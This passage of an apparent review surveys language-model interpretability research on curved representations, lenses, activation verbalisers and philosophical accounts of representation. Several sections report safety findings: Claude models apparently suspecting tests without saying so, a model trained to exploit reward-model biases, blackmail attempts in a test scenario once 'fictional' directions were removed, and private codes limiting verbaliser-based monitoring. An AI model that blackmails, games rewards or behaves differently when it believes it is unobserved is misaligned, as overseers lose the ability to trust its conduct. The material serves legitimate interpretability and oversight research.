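new y = x sin θ + y cos θ

Saturday (k = 5) is at (−0.22, −0.97). To add three days we rotate by 154°, whose cosine is −0.90 and sine 0.43:

new x = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(0.43) = 0.62

new y = (−0.22)(0.43) + (−0.97)(−0.90) = 0.78

This is the point for Tuesday (k = 1). The calculation needs no special step for the end of the week, because a full turn returns to the start. Small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use circular representations, so it was reasonable to suspect that language models did too.

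Engels and colleagues tested the circle with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear probe for the circle's two coordinates, moved the activations at "Monday" to the point for another day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations at that word. The circle therefore carries enough information for these models to identify the day in the question. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

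The test doesn't show that the models add by rotating. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search to show that Llama-3.1-8B combines the starting month and the number of months to add in the MLP at layer 18. At that layer, the activations at the token where the model answers don't form a clear circle for the resulting month. A clear circle appears only around layers 22 to 25.

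When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month two places after December. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the months questions, swaps into addition problems gave the predicted number over 60% of the time and never a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 also led to different numbers, although both sums mean March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The model must therefore add ordinary numbers first and then convert the sum to a month.

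The addition involves circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They could also steer the answers with probes for these circles, but only with very strong interventions. The calendar circle probably represents the day or month in the question, but it is unlikely to be what the model uses to add.

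### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle drawn through seven points also includes the positions between them, which may not represent anything in the model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted one smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each day of the week and another through its average output probabilities. They then compared tables of distances, as in RSA. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between the activations had a correlation of 0.89. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 for distances along the activation curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

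In a steering test, moving the activations along the curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order, while moving them in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. This is good evidence that the curve is a better path for steering than a straight line, but weaker evidence that every point on the curve represents something.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, close to the output, where a small change in the activations leads fairly directly to a small change in the answer. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, its behaviour changed in steps, barely altering near each day and altering quickly in between. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday words, but a weaker version remained after they excluded those words.

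The gaps between days on the circle might still represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts for clock times, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then steered the model's activations halfway to the next or previous day on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which moved the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large pushes along a direction outside the circle's plane moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

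Expressions of doubt between two days didn't fill the gaps either, but mostly moved the activations towards the centre along the line for one of the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states. The evidence is convincing for weekdays, but it may not carry over to continuous quantities, since there are only seven weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that steering along curves for colour and temperature changes a model's output smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also finds marked curvature in how models represent the average of a distribution, even though a linear probe can read that average over a small range.

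### A curve that counts characters

Many documents start a new line after a fixed number of characters. To predict these breaks, a language model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

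The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985). Capturing 95% of the variation in these averages took six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Along a straight line, 150 values would be either too close together to distinguish or very far from the origin, while giving each value its own dimension would use too many of them. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the activations much larger. Ten dictionary entries covered overlapping stretches of the curve, and one of these entries was active at counts from about 35 to 55.

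Erasing the subspace that contains the curve increased the model's prediction error mainly where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the apparent count from its true value of 42 to another value c:

h′ = h − (mean activations at 42) + (mean activations at c)

The edit changed whether the model started a new line, even when restricted to the six dimensions. The prediction was specific, as in the Othello experiments, so the result is strong evidence that the model uses the curve.

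The model also represents the width of the previous line as a curve. Certain attention heads rotate the count and width curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes each head respond when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. If each quantity had only one dimension, comparing the two would just multiply them, and the product has no natural point at which to break the line.

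### The onion code

All these curves lie in small subspaces, so linear tools can still find them. The "onion" code is harder to detect with such tools. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them, which requires each network to hold the whole sequence in one hidden state (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). The researchers first looked for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols, but neither search succeeded in the smallest networks.

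Those networks instead mark a symbol's position only by the size of its contribution to the state. This is like storing the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 0.372. The largest part, 0.3, gives the first digit, and subtracting it leaves 0.072, whose largest part gives the second. The network likewise outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, receives it back as its next input, removes it from the state and goes on to the next symbol.

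To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced the symbol at position j with another:

h′ = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the two symbols, and sⱼ is a learned scale for the position, which can differ between neurons. The table shows how often each kind of intervention had the intended effect.

| Proposed code | 64 units (%) | 256 units (%) | 1,024 units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
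| One subspace per position | 0 | 18 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1 | 97 | 100 |
| Onion | 87 | 91 | 94 |

Removing the exponential change in scale from one position to the next reduced accuracy for 64 units to 21%. The onion intervention also works in large networks that store the positions in separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case for onions in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear alternatives.

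Ordinary linear and MLP probes couldn't recover the full sequence from the 64-unit networks either. Only probes that decoded one symbol at a time, using each decoded symbol to find the next, could recover it.

Zhang and McCoy fitted sums to recurrent networks in which a vector for each digit combines with a vector for its position. These sums help explain the difference. A linear probe can separate the positions if no position vector is a linear combination of the others. In a pure onion code, the position "vectors" are single numbers, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so each is a multiple of the others. Zhang and McCoy's networks had 256 hidden units, enough for Csordás and colleagues' networks to use mostly linear codes. So far, the onion code has been found only in small networks trained to repeat symbols in order, and nobody has shown that large language models use it.

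## Turning activations into words

A researcher who has found a direction, a dictionary entry or a curve still has to work out what it represents, usually by comparing many inputs. Other tools turn activations directly into words. Lenses give a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Activation verbalisers are language models that write phrases or sentences about a set of activations.

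### Three lenses

A transformer predicts the next token by multiplying its final residual stream by a table of weights, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same step to the residual stream h at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activations and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The method assumes that every layer uses the same direction for the same word. This is roughly true of late layers, but in early layers the resulting words often make no sense.

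The tuned lens adds a linear correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + c))

Training adjusts A and c until the result is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens therefore has the same weakness as a probe. It picks up anything that predicts the answer, whether or not the model uses it.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the trained correction with a measured effect:

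J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The derivative is a table showing how much a small change to each number in the earlier layer at token t changes each number in the final residual stream at token t′. J is the average of these tables over a thousand prompts and every pair of tokens in which t′ is the same as t or comes later. If J left h unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. Each row of W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction in the earlier layer that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

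In the toy network, the output is (h₁ + h₂)/2, so J is (½, ½) and Jh = a. This lens can't read b, which has no effect on the output, though a probe on the same layer can. Because J is an average, a J-lens finds only information that affects the model's words in a consistent direction. For example, if the output is s·h, where s is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the rest, the derivative is s, which averages to zero. The lens then shows nothing, although the output depends entirely on h.

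### Swapping one word for another

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so almost any activation is some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of only a few of these vectors, usually 25 at most. The J-space accounts for no more than about 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

To test whether a model uses it, they swap two words. If v₁ and v₂ are the words' vectors, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of each that best fit h, then

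h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)(v₁ − v₂)

exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of h alone. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, it chose soccer, and swapping "soccer" with "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". That is unsurprising, because the definition of a J-lens vector already refers to its effect on the model's words.

Questions with an unspoken middle step are a better test. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the middle step worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer did, so the effect probably doesn't come from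 the "spider" vector containing some of the vector for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a simple kind of probe, the difference-of-means direction. They computed one for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the related J-space amounts at their normal values. So most of what this kind of probe picks out seems to have little effect of its own on the answer.

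The vectors also affect what a model reports about itself. In one test, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model usually named the word when describing the thought, and didn't mention it before then. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-lens vectors between tokens cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

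### Processing that bypasses the J-space

The paper's title comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes separately and that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace. If language models have something similar, they should also do a good deal of processing outside it.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Researchers could read the word "Spanish" with the lens in all three tasks, but only the first two depended on it.

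Counting characters gave a different pattern. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same swap never moved the line breaks. Presumably the model counts with something like the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku and puts the result into words only when a task requires it. An empty J-lens readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks some information or isn't using it.

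They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a band of layers, but kept the vectors for any word the model was about to say. Accuracy on questions with a middle step fell sharply, almost to zero when the band was widest. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment and judgements of grammar was almost unaffected. On arithmetic problems, performance fell much less when the model could write out its working.

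These results make a good case that a small part of the activations has a special role in report and multi-step reasoning. The case for calling everything else "automatic" is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that independence from it could serve as a definition of automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the J-space whatever the experiments showed. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

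The lens also has practical limits. It has one vector per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related.

### The J-lens on open models

Work on open models has reproduced some of these findings. In *J-space, open models*, Elie compared the J-lens vectors of different layers in Qwen3-1.7B and found the same early block, long middle block and short late block that the Anthropic team had described. Elie says they are not an expert in the field and that an AI agent ran and wrote up nearly all of these experiments.

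The same project casts doubt on the comparison with a workspace that holds information over time. In six models, at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect on the output carried over to the next token. After that drop, the effect of a change in the middle layers seemed to last within a window of 128 tokens. In a Qwen model, it was 56% as strong after 96 tokens as after 12. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the figure was 26%, and the effect kept fading. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also found that the effects are concentrated at short distances and at a few tokens, and proposed building the lens from only the strongest pairs of tokens. These studies measured average strength, so they don't show whether the models reason with the vectors.

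Further training can change what the lens shows. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its layers more than once. In the original model, the language of a passage was easier to read when the task required knowing it. In a version trained further on reasoning, the language was equally easy to read whether or not the task required it, as in Sonnet 4.5. The paper treats this difference as a lead to follow up, because it comes from a single condition.

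### Models that describe activations

A sentence can express a relation or a plan, which words from a fixed list can't. The simplest verbalisers, methods that describe activations in sentences, need no training. Patchscopes (2024) copies an activation into a prompt in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and an unmodified language model continues the text. SelfIE, from the same year, works similarly.

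LatentQA trains the model that does the reading. Its examples pair activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know, because they wrote the instruction that shaped the activations. One instruction, for instance, asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The reader sees activations from later in the conversation and has to say how the assistant will engage the user. Activation oracles, from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, add yes-or-no questions and the task of predicting nearby tokens. An oracle receives the activation h through its own residual stream r, at a placeholder token in an early layer:

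new r = r + ‖r‖ h/‖h‖

The formula scales h to the length of r before adding it.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They used each method to answer two questions about a short text, one about its topic and one about a detail, from only the activation at the last token. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

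| Method | Trained to read activations? | Topic | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | No | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SelfIE | No | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | Yes | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Training clearly helps, but it requires questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. The loss is

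L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of dictionary entries. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so both were first trained on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's style close to that of these summaries. Trained NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

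The descriptions have helped researchers find flawed training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the replies, and they found such examples.

They also used edited descriptions to steer the model. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no instruction to choose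 an odd number, so this is fairly good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

### Enough to identify an activation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

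A verbaliser could call the toy network's four hidden states "cat", "dog", "horse" and "goose". Once the reconstructor had learned which word went with which state, the loss would be zero even though every description was false. An accurate verbaliser that wrote "both inputs are +1" for the state (2, 0) would also have a loss of zero, but that description would not show that the network uses a and ignores b.

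*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the text is true. If someone consistently replaces one text with another and adjusts the reconstructor to match, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the new text in the ordinary way will draw different conclusions.

In practice, NLAs start from readable summaries and stay close to their style, which should make arbitrary codes less likely. But the verbaliser also inherits another model's guesses. Šekrst and Geld would prefer to judge an explanation by intervening on the model, as when researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. The steering experiments with edited descriptions come close to this standard. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment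 about rewards shows a causal link, but say the state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about what will earn a reward.

They also criticise Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", for encouraging readers to treat a description of Claude's activations as Claude's own account.

### How much of the text is true?

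An NLA can reconstruct activations well while describing the text inaccurately. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one first trained on ordinary summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, their FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims about the text plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. Training for reconstruction had made the first NLA less accurate, since 21% of its claims were plausible at the start.

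This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. These NLAs were small and had little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, and about 64% of its claims about themes were correct, compared with 24% of those about specific details.

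In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether reconstruction depends on particular claims by making each of 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA's descriptions false and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing had little effect on reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general topic.

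Dingeto also found private codes in small models trained on artificial stories. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor used some false statements as signals. A second reconstructor, which had never seen that verbaliser's text, used them much less. Evidence from larger models is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction, though either change would break a code based on exact wording. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two released NLAs.

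Denamganaï's main test is closer to how a safety monitor would use these tools. A judge reads an NLA's description and has to rank a true account of a conversation above similar accounts with one or two false claims. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a judge with mismatched evidence, so 0% means the description is no help and 100% means a perfect ranking. A language model judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored between 92% and 100% when given the conversation itself, 19% with an activation oracle's answers, and no more than 7% with the logit lens. The NLA descriptions were much better for identifying which of several unrelated conversations an activation came from, as expected from training that rewards identification.

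Descriptions may be poor because the activation lacks the missing information. Dingeto thinks this explains many of the missing details, because a probe also recovered specific facts much less accurately than topics. But it can't explain the results of Denamganaï's last experiment, in which a prompt contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges learned little from the other tools either. So a verbaliser can miss information that a linear probe finds, even when the verbaliser is a modified copy of the model under study.

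### Knowledge from elsewhere

A verbaliser can also write something true that it didn't get from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether automated investigators could discover why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. The model had been trained on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and had learned to exploit those biases. The NLA's training data didn't include the documents, but its descriptions mentioned the biases and sometimes named the study, which helped the investigators find the cause. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also held that knowledge. The success shows that the tool is useful for an audit, but not how much of the information came from each activation.

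An activation oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes to the wording of questions moved the scores by as much as ten percentage points. An NLA receives no question, so it can't guess this way. But many tests of NLAs cover things that are obvious from the input text, such as a user's occupation, and a language model given that text would probably do well on them without any activations.

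The hardest claims to check are about what a model thinks but doesn't say. On 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, the NLA suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and on seven of those tests the model never said so. The rate fell or stayed the same when researchers made prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which only registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The results are good evidence that the NLA tracks some difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that this difference is a belief about being tested.

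### Proposed remedies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. In their data, recurring claims were more often true. This is sensible advice, though a wrong guess that fits the whole passage could also recur.

Zhao and colleagues reward accuracy directly. Their method, AVPO, tries to rebuild the source text from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only that text. Training favours reconstructions that preserve the topic, details, names and numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores rose to 0.59 for topic and 0.62 for detail, well above those in the table, though over a quarter of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method also works when a smaller model from another family reads the activation, so its success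 doesn't depend on knowledge that only the original model had. But it rewards accuracy about the input, so it can't correct mistakes about what the model does with that input.

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. A method called RECAP adds linear classifiers during training so that chosen facts remain easy for a probe to read. In a small Pythia model, a new probe then separated true from false claims about those facts with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The probe still caught false claims edited to get a high reconstruction score. The verbaliser stated the facts correctly less than half of the time, so the safeguard is the probe. The probe also covers only facts chosen in advance, which gives up the main advantage of an NLA.

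### Content or vehicle?

Experimenters can use a J-lens to form a hypothesis about both vehicle and content, because it pairs each word (the content) with a direction in the activations (the vehicle) that they can remove or swap. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The words only approximately describe what these directions represent, but the experiment shows where in the activations to look.

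A verbaliser's text describes the whole activation at one layer and token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the activation led to a given statement. A true description would therefore show what information the activation carries, but not which part of the activation carries it.

The reconstructor can help narrow the search. If a researcher changes one claim in a description and reconstructs the activation from both versions, the difference between the reconstructions is a direction that might carry that claim. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse and added the resulting direction, which worked about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently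 produced "mouse", but the NLA was applied to a layer where earlier experiments had located the plan for the rhyme.

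## What makes a found pattern a representation

Harding would count a pattern of activations as a representation of some property of the input if the pattern carries information about that property, the network uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

### Why ask for all three

Information alone is too cheap, because almost everything correlates with something else. A printed map of Toronto, in an example from Yetman, carries information about the city's streets, but also about which ink the factory had in stock. Information is also symmetric:

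I(X; Y) = I(Y; X)

If smoke carries information about fire, then fire carries exactly as much information about smoke, but nobody thinks that fire represents smoke.

The use criterion excludes information that doesn't affect what the system does. A map carries information about both the streets and the ink it was printed with, but someone finding their way uses only the information about streets. When a system uses a representation, the representation can also help explain why the system succeeds. For example, BERT might assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave" after "The man with the children" because one of its states carries the information that "man" is singular and later layers use it.

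If the information a network carries explains its successes, errors in that information should explain some of its failures. Harding distinguishes such errors from the absence of a representation. A layer that carries no information about parts of speech can't misrepresent a word's part of speech. Misrepresentation requires a pattern that generally tracks the property and a particular activation that causes errors in later layers.

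The toy network has hidden activations (a + b, a − b) and outputs a. Suppose a fault produces the hidden state (0, −2) when both inputs are +1. That state normally occurs when a is −1 and b is +1, so the network wrongly outputs −1. Adding (2, 2) restores the proper state, (2, 0), and corrects the output, so the faulty state misrepresented a. Suppose instead that the fault produces (0, 2), which normally occurs when a is +1 and b is −1. A probe would read b wrongly, but the output is still correct, and repairing the state wouldn't improve it. The network hasn't misrepresented b, because it doesn't use b.

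### The criteria as experiments

To turn the criteria into experiments, Harding needs to know how the later layers read a property, which nobody can observe directly. She therefore uses probes as stand-ins. Only successful probes that are plausible proxies for the later layers count, so if those layers are linear, the probes should be too. Let g be such a probe, h the original activations and h′ the activations after an edit. There are three kinds of edit:

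- **Ablate** makes every plausible probe less certain about the property: H(g(h′)) > H(g(h)), where H is entropy. If the network uses the property, its output should get worse.
- **Modify** moves every plausible probe towards a chosen answer q: KL(q‖g(h′)) < KL(q‖g(h)). The output should change in the way the proposed explanation predicts.
- **Correct** is a modify edit in which q is the true answer. If the activations misrepresented the property, the output should improve.

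As a control, probes for other properties must give nearly the same readings after each edit as before. Otherwise, an experimenter who tries to remove the information that "man" is singular might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, and wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the loss of number information.

### "Waltzes" taken for a verb

In Harding's imaginary example, BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", supposedly because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. Suppose a probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.9 and "noun" 0.1. With these invented numbers, the edits would have the following effects:

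| Activations | Verb | Noun | Entropy (bits) | KL from the true answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| After ablate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After correct | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The experimenter chooses a layer, trains several part-of-speech probes on it and edits the activations until they all predict "noun". The outputs of probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", should barely change. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the explanation is right, BERT should assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

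Ablation might also help when the model misrepresents a sentence, because an uncertain reading is closer to the truth than a confident mistake. To test whether the model uses the pattern, the experimenter therefore needs sentences that the model represents correctly, where ablation should worsen its performance.

A rise in the probability of "grammatical" could also mean that the edit makes BERT more likely to classify any sentence as grammatical. To check this, the experimenter could apply the same edit to "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. If the edit makes BERT treat "waltzes" as a noun, the sentence is left without a verb, and the probability of "grammatical" should fall.

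### How close real methods come

Activation patching seems ideal as a modify edit when the two inputs differ only in the property of interest, but Harding points out that such pairs are hard to find outside simple cases. Patching also assumes that the network represents the second input correctly, which isn't guaranteed. To explain an error, we need to know what would have happened if the component had represented the original sentence correctly, but patching shows what would have happened if it had been in the state it was in for another sentence.

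Iterative nullspace projection approximates ablation, but only for linear probes. It also makes the probes completely uncertain when a smaller increase in uncertainty would be enough, so it is more likely to disturb other properties.

Gradient methods come closest to a correct edit. They change the activations in small steps that lower a probe's error, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's board. To protect other properties, Harding suggests minimising

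L = CE(p, g(h′)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′))

CE is cross-entropy and p is the true answer. The sum runs over probes g_Y for the other properties, and each λ_Y sets how much a change in that property counts. The same method can ablate a property if p is replaced with a uniform distribution.

No experiment can meet the conditions perfectly. Researchers cannot train every plausible probe, and Harding says that which probes are plausible is an open problem. They also cannot control for every other property, so she recommends controlling for many and comparing the side effects with those of random edits of the same size. Later layers may compensate for an edit in an early layer, so she suggests using the logit lens to check how the edit changes the prediction at each later layer.

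Evidence of representation therefore comes in degrees, and Harding thinks the threshold should depend on what we want to explain. If no edit can change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the pattern represents.

### When is it an error?

An observer could also deny that BERT made any internal mistake. Perhaps the state we label "verb" means "verb, or a noun like 'waltzes' in a sentence like this one", in which case it would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a theorist can turn any error into a success by adding "or" and the misclassified case to the content.

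The same problem arises when researchers match a network to an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal, but treats one unequal pair as equal. If we match the network to a simple algorithm without this exception, it misrepresents that pair. If we match it to an algorithm that includes the exception, the fit is perfect and the network misrepresents nothing. So we can say that the network has made an error only if we prefer the algorithm that fits less well.

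Geiger and colleagues give two possible reasons to call the exceptional response an error. Simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better, and the larger system may tend to correct the response. Training corrects it by penalising wrong answers, which is a good reason to call the response an error while the network is still learning. After training ends, the judgement depends on the network's history or on the simplicity of the explanation.

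### What gives a state its content

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops one of the accounts behind Harding's criteria. Shea's view, called varitel semantics, starts with a task that the system performs robustly because selection or learning has stabilised that behaviour. An internal state represents a condition in the world if it carries information about that condition and carrying that information helps explain how the system succeeds at the task. Shea gives the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder despite changing obstacles. A purely physical explanation would differ for each route, but an explanation based on the squirrel's representations of the goal and the surrounding space can cover them all.

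Teleosemantic theories tie content to function, usually a function that evolution has selected. They disagree about which part of the system determines content. Suppose a cell in a frog's visual system fires when a fly passes. For Ruth Millikan, content depends on the mechanisms that use the signal. Snapping at things has helped frogs survive only when those things were food, so the signal means food. For Karen Neander, content depends on the mechanism that produces the signal. If that mechanism's function is to respond to small dark moving things, the signal means "small dark moving thing". In a neural network, the earlier layers would produce the signal and the later layers would use it.

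In causal-role theories, a state's content depends instead on how the state interacts with inputs, outputs and other states. In the equality network, one internal variable means "these two match" because of its position between the inputs and the answer. Geiger and colleagues use this account only for intermediate states and assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. In some versions of conceptual-role semantics, a state's content is nothing more than its role.

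Rosa Cao's pragmatism puts more weight on what representational explanations are useful for. Yetman quotes her requirement that changing a representation should change behaviour "in *intelligible ways relating to the putative content*". For example, changing a representation from singular to plural should alter verb forms. An edit that made the model write gibberish would fail this requirement. Harding describes her own approach, which puts operational tests before a full theory, as a kind of representational pragmatism.

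Egan is also a pragmatist about content but not about vehicles. Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan thinks computations operate on real physical structures, but content is a gloss that researchers add because it is useful. On this view, an experimenter can discover a vehicle, but no further experiment could establish one true content for it.

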